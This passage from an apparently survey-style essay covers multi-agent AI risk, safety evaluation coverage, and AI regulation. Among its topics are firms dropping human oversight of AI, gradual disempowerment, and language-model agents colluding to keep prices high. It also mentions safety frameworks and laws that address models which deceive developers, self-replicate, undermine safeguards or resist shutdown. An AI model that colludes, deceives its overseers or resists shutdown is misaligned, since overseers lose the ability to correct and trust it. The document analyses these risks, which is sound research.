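Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the production web story needed a new unit of analysis. He argued that a firm with aligned AI would automate as fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but would still use the proceeds for its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its machines would work hard to secure more for them. Christiano's central examples of misalignment include an automated chief executive that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants, so on this reading the production web is the same single-agent failure occurring in many firms.

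Christiano also thought competition too weak to force people out. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one owner, who wants to spend more on human needs, reinvests 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, the owner has this fraction of their original share:

10,000^(0.95 / 0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The owner has lost about a third of their share of a vastly richer world. Christiano's own rough estimate was a half, which doesn't change the conclusion.

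Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If each of a machine's decisions has a 99.99% chance of matching its owner's wishes, the chance that 10,000 independent decisions all match is about 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. This calculation counts every mismatch equally and ignores later correction, which Christiano would expect from an aligned system. But Critch thought competition would also remove the opportunities for correction. In his account, the automated chief executive consults the board regularly at first, but this slows the company down. The board therefore cuts back the consultations, even though the machine warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board wants the others to stop cutting back, but none manages to arrange it.

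Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where new researchers should go. Critch reasoned that companies already had strong commercial reasons to make AI do what they wanted, so an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach agreements. Christiano thought that aligning each system with its user was still the easiest way to reduce the danger. Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano. He argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, so if their AI advisers honestly warned them of extinction, they would have the means and the motive to force a slowdown. Critch's personal estimate was still a 10% or greater chance this century of extinction caused by rival cultures gradually giving up control, against at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

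### Two firms with obedient machines

This example shows what alignment can and can't fix. Two firms must each decide whether to keep human oversight of their AI. Oversight prevents expensive mistakes but slows a firm down, so a firm that drops it takes customers from one that doesn't. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
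|---|---|---|
| A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops oversight | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Firms A and B each ask their own AI what to do, and each AI faithfully works out what is best for its own firm. If B keeps oversight, A gets a payoff of 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops oversight, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. A's AI therefore recommends dropping oversight whatever B does, and B's AI does the same. Both firms drop oversight and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

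An audit of either machine would find that it gave its owner correct advice. Making the machines more obedient wouldn't help, since neither disobeyed. A machine could help by putting the other firm's interests into its calculation. If it valued each unit of the rival's payoff at a fraction w of its own firm's, it would recommend oversight in both cases when:

3 + 3w > 4 + w and 1 + 4w > 2 + 2w

Both conditions hold if w is more than one half. But such a machine no longer does what its firm wants, and the firm could replace it with one that does.

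The other remedies change the situation that the machines face. A regulator could fine any firm that drops oversight. The fine has to exceed 1, or 4 if inspectors catch only one offender in four. The firms could also sign an enforceable agreement, so that each keeps oversight as long as the other does. Or they might cooperate because they expect to meet again. Suppose each firm keeps oversight until the other drops it and then drops it for good, and let δ be the chance that the competition lasts for another round. Keeping oversight pays at least as well as dropping it when:

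3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least one half. Each firm must also be able to see what the other has done, which is harder when the decision is about software a rival runs in-house.

The example supports one of Critch's claims, that obedient machines can produce a result none of their owners wants. As Christiano argued, how much this matters depends on the size of the payoffs. If oversight were so cheap that dropping it raised a firm's payoff only from 3 to 3.01, both firms would still be tempted to drop it, but a fine of 0.02 would be enough to stop them. Better alignment research might bring the cost of oversight down that far by making machines easier to check.

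The table also covers only the two firms. If the mistakes harmed only the public, the firms might be content to drop oversight together and would have no reason to bargain.

### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted these problems by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome better for some of them and worse for none, as the two firms do. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high. The ability to make and keep agreements would help the two firms, but it would also help sellers collude.

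Hammond and colleagues conclude that, for AI safety, "Alignment is Not Enough". They also object to testing models one at a time, because an attacker can divide a cyberattack into steps and give each one to a different model, none of which would have carried out the whole attack. Some methods of supervising AI use one machine to check another, which fails if the two collude.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need them. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so a business that ignored what people wanted would find few workers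 and few customers.

AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and governments. If machines did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want to buy. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to represent them. Companies that kept strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that didn't. Each change could also make the others harder to reverse, since rich companies can influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction without any machine seizing power, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

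In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that such accounts treat technology as the main actor and give society too small a part. The feedback loops they describe only make the danger worse. People who believe that AI threatens their livelihoods may organise, strike or change the law well before the technology matures, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruption may come from such upheavals as well as from the technology itself.

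The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the pressure on each institution also weakens the others that people might use to resist. But they describe how resistance could fail without establishing that it would. A better theory would have to explain when public opposition slows AI adoption, and the history of earlier technologies could provide evidence.

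Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as one system and can test it before release. *Distributional AGI Safety* instead describes a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability comes from a network of more limited agents. To produce a financial report, one agent might plan the work, a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. Such a network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no single developer could test it.

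They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the network, and regulation. The market would be partly or wholly sealed off from the open internet and real financial systems. The layers could fail together if many of the agents are copies with the same faults, as could chatbot filters built from one model. Reid and colleagues call correlated failures among similar agents "monoculture collapse".

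Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, aim to explain such failures as well as classify them. They focus on the point where one agent's output becomes another's input, and on the rules that govern the exchange. The designer sets these rules, such as who can see which messages, who acts first and how much each agent remembers. Researchers can change one rule at a time in a simulation, find out which ones produce a harmful pattern, and redesign the system to prevent it. In *Institutional AI* (2026), several of the same researchers propose monitoring agents while they work and using rewards and penalties to make good behaviour more rewarding for them, as the fine does in the example of the two firms.

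### Roads, lakes and news feeds

Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination by training one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in two. Each specialised model would have passed a driving test written for its own country, so the fault appeared only when they shared a road. This is the clearest case of a failure that tests of single models would miss, though telling both models which country they were in might well have prevented it.

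Conflict appears in GovSim, a test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment that they can pollute. Each model gains by taking more, but if they all take too much, the resource collapses. Among 15 models, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Unlike the driving result, this failure doesn't come from a missing fact that someone could supply.

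Pierucci and colleagues' news-feed experiment looked for herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others do. Agents browsed a feed of 48 items and decided which to endorse. The researchers shuffled the order each time and varied whether agents could see how many endorsements an item already had. Random choices would average position 24 or 25, but the agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Visible endorsements made items near the top more likely to be chosen, though a large number had no more effect than a small one, and they didn't lead agents to choose items near the bottom.

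The "herding" result is less about groups than the word suggests. The individual model already tends to pick items at the top of a list, and a tester could find this tendency with one agent and one list. It becomes a collective problem when a platform shows every agent the same ranking, because whoever controls the ranking can then direct thousands of agents to the same item. A researcher would therefore need to study both the model and the platform to explain how the tendency causes harm.

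Other results are harder to trace to individual agents. *Agentic Microphysics* cites experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions and developed biases that the same models didn't show alone. It also cites simulated markets in which competing models, without being told to collude, divided the products between them, which kept prices high. Telling the models not to collude may fail if collusion is still profitable, but rules enforced from outside the models can reduce collusion.

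### From simulated populations to real ones

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns older software. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by the economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose by 28% once both had adopted such software. Margins didn't change when only one had. Because the effect depended on both stations using the software, an auditor who examined one station's program might have found an ordinary pricing tool.

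This shows that collusion between machines, or something with the same effect on customers, can happen in a real market. But the petrol stations' programs weren't language models, and the experiments with language models used simulated markets. Simulated agents usually know the rules and face no competition authority. They may also be copies of one model with no memory of earlier rounds, as the news-feed agents nearly were, whereas real agents will come from several companies, and people will supervise some of them. Simulated patients were much more uniform than real ones, and simulated markets may have the same weakness.

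Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, so a driving failure by GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about current models. Conflict and collusion may instead get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing their owners' interests at the expense of others. The age of a model is therefore less of an objection to the evidence on collusion, although someone should repeat the GovSim test with current agents before drawing conclusions about them.

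Pierucci and colleagues accept that a simulation needs to match data from real settings before it can support strong claims, and their method ends by checking for that match. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for a company that controls all of its agents. The company starts with simulations, then studies records of how the agents behave in use, and increases their responsibilities in stages. They warn that even in this case, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. For example, they can reinforce one another's mistakes or get stuck in conversations that never finish.

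Evidence about how agents interact across companies is harder to get, because no single company has all the logs and each may regard its own as a trade secret. Researchers have partly made up for this with hypothetical scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an electricity network in which trading agents could copy one another and destabilise prices, and a welfare system in which agents that share information could end up scoring citizens even though nobody designed a scoring system. Investigators can use such scenarios to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely it is.

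### If one system were far ahead

All of this assumes that several systems have enough power to affect the outcome. If one company owned both firms in the example, it would compare their total payoffs, which would be 6 if both kept oversight, 5 if one dropped it and 4 if both dropped it. It would therefore keep oversight without a regulator forcing it to. A single AI far more capable than any other would end the race in a similar way. The most important question would then be whether that AI did what people intended, which is the question the early theorists started with.

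Some kinds of many-agent failure could still happen if one system became dominant. Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues note, so a dominant system would probably run as a very large number of instances. These would have little reason to fight over shared goals, but they could still misunderstand one another. They would also all have the same faults, with no independent system to notice them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose work and political influence to machines, and this could happen as easily with one company's machines as with those of many.

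Some of Critch's critics argued that people could ask aligned systems to design better ways of cooperating, which would put work on alignment before work on cooperation. This plan works only if the systems become good enough at bargaining before competition leads their owners to give up control. The example of the two firms shows that owners could give up control while their systems were still giving them correct advice.

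Tomašev and colleagues' case for the patchwork has also become weaker in one respect. They pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours, which made it natural to expect general ability to come from groups. By November 2026, METR estimated that the best agents could complete tasks that take people about a working week. Cost is still a reason to use many smaller agents, because a company won't pay for the most capable model when a cheaper one does the work well enough. But a single agent can now do much of what once required a group, so a network's capabilities may depend heavily on its strongest member.

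## Which units do published tests and current rules cover?

Researchers have argued for studying every unit from a single model to an economy full of agents. In practice, the tests people run and the legal responsibilities of companies have concentrated on the model. In late 2026, however, several proposals turned to the company that trains it.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, contains the best-known count of safety tests by unit. It divides the tests into three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last. Capability tests examine the AI and its technical parts, including its training data and filters. Human interaction tests examine what happens to the people who use it, and systemic impact tests examine its effects on society, the economy and the environment.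 The capability layer covers both models and agents, and the systemic layer corresponds roughly to the sociotechnical system.

Their main example is misinformation. The last column of the table comes from a companion article, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), which suggests who should lead at each layer.

| Layer | Question about misinformation | Typical methods | Who is best placed to test |
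|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the AI say something false? | Benchmarks, human ratings, simulated attacks | Model developers |
| Human interaction | Do its users come to believe false things? | Experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | Makers of applications, public authorities |
| Systemic impact | Do people lose trust in shared sources of information? | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts | Wider public bodies and researchers |

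Researchers can work on all three layers at once. Clear labels in an application may keep a model's frequent false statements from doing much harm, but even rare ones may do harm if millions of people trust the model completely.

Weidinger and colleagues then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to December 2023 and found the same pattern among more than 200 evaluations. Tests of human interaction or systemic impact were more common for some harms, such as damage to people's autonomy or to the environment.

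These figures predate most of the experiments on sycophancy and emotional reliance, so the share for human interaction may well have grown. The count also gives a month-long trial with a thousand people the same weight as a list of questions that a program can mark in an hour.

### What later surveys counted

Nobody has repeated the three-layer count in the same way, but later surveys show where particular kinds of test are concentrated. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, nearly all published by August 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% applied to the model, 42.6% to its output and 25.4% to users' interaction with the output, with some applying to more than one. The model or its output was assessed by 87.5% of fairness measures, while 96.4% of trust measures assessed users' interaction with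 the output.

So the measures that computer scientists built for AI ethics also focused on the model, years after "Fairness and Abstraction" had called that a mistake. The survey somewhat overstates this focus because it left out fieldwork and other research published outside computing.

Safety benchmarks are narrower still. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Just two tested for unanticipated risks. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was a pass or failure rate, so a rude joke and instructions for a weapon count as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

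In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

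The gap between the two scores partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside work on each subject, so what they found nearly always contained relevant information, whereas a developer that disclosed nothing scored zero. The change over time is more informative than the gap. Developers' scores for reporting environmental costs fell from an average of 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and outsiders could add little because they don't know whom a company hired.

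Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on trust, inequality and employment because these depend on how people use a model. Even a survey of "social impact" therefore mostly covers what a developer can report before anyone has chosen an application. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon in AI.

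### Why most tests stop at the model

Cost is a better explanation for universities than for leading developers, which can easily afford studies with people. Time is a bigger constraint for a developer that plans to release a model in three weeks.

Developers in a hurry also reuse tests. According to Rauh and colleagues, OpenAI's report on GPT-3 used a modified version of a 2019 test of bias in the sentiment of generated text. DeepMind expanded the test for its Gopher model, and Google then used the expanded set of prompts to test PaLM 2 for toxicity. Reuse makes results easier to compare but can spread a narrow definition of harm. Two popular tests of gender bias began as tests of whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measure bias by how gender is linked to occupation, as did 23% of the tests of representation and toxicity in the 2024 survey.

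Outsiders, by contrast, can send thousands of questions to a model through an API, which lets other programs use the model, but they usually can't see its training data, its filters or its users' conversations. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the method of access and the ability to search the web affected a model's output. A test through the API may therefore misrepresent the product, even before its users are taken into account.

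Yu and colleagues show how much a little information about use can change a result. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are:

frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. From the benchmark alone, a failure looks about seven times as likely in the second category. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of the total and requests for sexual content 5.93%. The formula then gives:

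self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000 requests

sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 1 in 110 requests

The difference is now about 800-fold. (Yu and colleagues' table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) A rare failure in a conversation about self-harm may still matter more, since the calculation leaves out severity. Developers have much better usage data than WildChat provides, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they disclose little beyond high-level statistics.

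There is also little agreement on how to measure effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that a benchmark question can have a correct answer, whereas how much reliance is harmful depends on the user, the setting and the course of the conversation. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by using people as judges. In one example from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Google asked experts to grade a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts could judge whether the answers were accurate, but the test couldn't show whether they would help a novice.

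Reuel and colleagues' evidence helps to show whether developers lack methods or incentives. Developers reported environmental impacts in 2022 and then largely stopped, so they can't have lacked a method. One person at a for-profit developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but the drop in reporting supports what these two said. For privacy and labour, the lack of reliable measures is a better explanation.

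### What the rules regulate

The unit a law names matters a great deal if regulation is one of the few things that make companies run a test. The European Union's AI Act sets one group of duties for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, and another for AI systems put to uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. Both can apply when a recruitment company builds its software on a general-purpose model. The model's developer has to assess dangers that could spread across the EU, while an employer who uses the software has to follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

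| Rule | What it mainly covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A highly capable model | Evaluate it, simulate attacks, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system in a particular use | Use it as instructed, under competent human oversight |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer and its most heavily trained models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents |
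| Frontier safety frameworks | A company's most capable models | Test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover harm across society but make each model's provider responsible for preventing it, so the unit of analysis is much larger than the unit of intervention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, even includes collusion between AI systems among the things a provider should consider.

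California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. The law therefore uses both the model and the company as units. Its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

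Companies wrote frontier safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework sets thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and states what the company will do when a model crosses one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares several frameworks, all of which cover misuse in biology, chemistry and computer security, as well as models that escape control. Under their frameworks, OpenAI studies whether a model might undermine its safeguards or keep itself running independently, and Google DeepMind considers models that interfere with attempts to shut them down. Early alignment theory raised these same concerns, and the frameworks turn them into things to test in a particular model.

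### From a legal term to a test

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should identify with suitable tools, including benchmarks. In November 2024, Apollo Research (2024), which tests AI for deception, complained that these capabilities were still unspecified, so evaluators had to guess which tests they would need.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that every provider of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Within weeks, *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) had sorted 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks into the EU's categories and found almost none about loss of control. It concluded that public benchmarks alone couldn't provide the evidence that the Code requires.

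The law has created demand for grades of models' systemic risk but has not settled what those grades should measure. By September 2026, a public dashboard was grading models from F− to A+. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) explains that users can change how much a model's capability counts towards its grade, which can substantially change which models look safest.

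Subjects missing from the law's list get less of this attention. Neither environmental harm nor bias is among the four named risks, although the Code also requires providers to look for other systemic risks. Other laws can draw attention to bias, as New York City's hiring law does by requiring yearly bias audits. The EU's list still allows evaluators to study more than models. Harmful manipulation is hard to assess without studying people, so the Code may increase demand for interaction studies if regulators refuse to accept benchmarks as a substitute.

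### Can training compute pick out risky models?

Laws need a way to decide which models to cover before anyone has tested them. Both the EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. A common estimate is:

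C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion weights and trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations, which is roughly California's threshold. A developer can calculate this before training begins, which is an advantage over a capability test.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, released figures that weaken the case for such thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra compute. A model below the threshold isn't a frontier model under California's law, however capable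 it is, though its developer can still have duties under that law if it has trained another model above the threshold.

An invented rate of progress shows why a fixed threshold becomes less useful. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take:

10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years

By then the model would fall far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Regulators could lower the thresholds each year, but they would then have to regulate more and more companies, many of whose models would be harmless. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) drew the more worrying conclusion that international agreements relying on monitoring large computing centres may miss developers who can manage with smaller ones.

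Kaplan's figures don't prove that the thresholds miss the most dangerous models. He was describing "most" of the Claude models, and a reply to backslashN pointed out that the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Also, not every advance in capability is dangerous. Compute remains a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, and the EU treats it only as a presumption, but low compute is a poor reason to leave a model unexamined.

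Kaplan was responding to another way of measuring a model, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, e^L, which is 4 if a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

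A limit on loss, unlike a compute threshold, would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms. But as Kaplan notes, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

### Rules for the laboratory

A model can also affect the world before its developer releases it. If the developer uses it to write code and run experiments, a test shortly before release comes too late to catch mistakes or sabotage in that work. This is one reason to regulate the developer as an organisation. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for this in 2025, proposing that a law could cover companies based on, for instance, their spending on AI research. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank's management and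 reserves as well as its individual products.

Dario Amodei, who helped describe the cleaning robot's five problems in 2016, is now chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He opposes a general pause, but his November proposals include mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, which could still focus on a model. Other proposals cover the laboratory and its training process: evaluators would work inside the company, the government could block risky training, and the company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

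Regulators would need different measurements for this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a system for tracking computing power. A company would log every task that uses its chips and publish the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%. A company could evade a limit on single training runs by splitting the work into smaller runs, but this wouldn't evade a limit on the total.

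A company could also cheat by labeling capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead, but no regulator has tried such a system.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early outside assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR access for the study, and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers know about the removal only because METR had secured the right to disclose it. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

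Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay in September by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November proposals partly address this objection by giving powers to the government, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they had a cool reception outside Anthropic.

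### The people behind a model

Singhal's more basic objection to model-centred rules is that they describe a model that deceives, escapes or "goes rogue" as if it were the sole author of its conduct, when its judgement comes from people. Singhal names four main sources of that judgement: the training data, people's rankings of its answers, the written principles its developer trained it on, and the thresholds that determine its safeguards. The sociologist Bruno Latour described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left. Singhal thinks a trained model carries people's judgements in the same way, although training can change them into something nobody intended.

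The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because developers have trained good judgement into the model. Singhal sees two dangers in it. First, the model has no information about a customer's intentions beyond what appears in its context, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also made about phishing. Second, if investigators blame the model, the developer will adjust the model and nobody will examine the decisions that led to the failure. This is the reverse of the moral crumple zone, because the machine is blamed for what people decided.

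Singhal finds this pattern in the wording of the rules. OpenAI's framework treats self-replication as a concern whether a model does it "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", so the definition does not depend on whether a person gave the instruction. California's definition of deception excludes evaluators' tests but does not mention anyone else who might have set the model up to deceive.

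The wording shows less about who is responsible than Singhal suggests. A law can describe an incident by what the model did and still hold a company responsible for it. SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident and penalises it for failing to. Singhal makes a stronger point in noting that the law creates no new liability for the harm itself.

It also makes sense to start with the model because it usually has one identifiable provider, which can change the weights, delay the release or withdraw the product. Thousands of people may have written its training data or ranked its answers, and hardly any could have foreseen a particular failure. Singhal accepts that people should answer for a failure according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. In most cases that means the developer, whom the rules on models already cover.

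Singhal warns that a flaw in one set of weights reaches every deployment. This is also a reason to test the weights before release, since individual customers are unlikely to notice a rare fault. Testing will still miss some failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system's reliance on outdated information, which may become apparent only in real use.

Singhal agrees that safeguards on models are necessary. The remaining dispute is over who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the frameworks, a company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Singhal calls this "security", meaning enforcing one's own boundary, and reserves "safety" for a level of risk that society has accepted. But a legislature could set the thresholds instead and still have evaluators test models, so the unit of analysis would stay the same.

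It would be easier to adopt Singhal's suggestion that incident reports record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. If an agent attacked a computer other than its permitted target, the report would name whoever set its permissions, chose its instructions and decided how closely to monitor it. Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe asked similar questions about Uber.

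## How much of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics comes from the unit of analysis?

In their best-known public clash, the two communities also disagreed about whether to blame a machine or the people behind it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose four listed authors all objected to the letter. In this quarrel, "AI safety" usually means the alignment community, although many of its critics also work to make AI safe.

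If the two sides disagree mainly because they study different things, they could settle much of the dispute by studying both. Studying both would help less if they disagree about which harms matter most or compete for the same money.

### The pause letter and its critics

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls for regulation covering transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Gebru and her three co-authors agreed with some recommendations in the open letter calling for an AI pause, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. But according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about "powerful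 digital minds" overshadowed those recommendations.

Part of this disagreement concerns the unit of analysis. The letter warned about what a future system might do, while its critics looked at companies already selling AI. But the pause it called for was also aimed at companies, since only they could carry it out. Mitchell raised different objections in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

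Later that year, *AI safety on whose terms?*, by Lazar and Nelson, extended the criticism to research. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda attracting this support couldn't answer the most important questions. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that researchers should place the risks of AI as a technical system within the larger social systems it belongs to. This criticism fits the unit explanation best, because Lazar and Nelson wanted to limit future dangers as well as present ones.

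### Studying the alignment community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the alignment community itself. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research, and prize competitions.

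These activities can support one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from people who share its concerns, and join an AI company. Forecasts of rapid progress give such students a reason to join, and attract more of them when progress is faster than predicted. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports Ahmed's observation that the Alignment Forum, an important website, serves some of the functions of a journal, with moderators deciding who counts as an expert. Funding also helped. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt.

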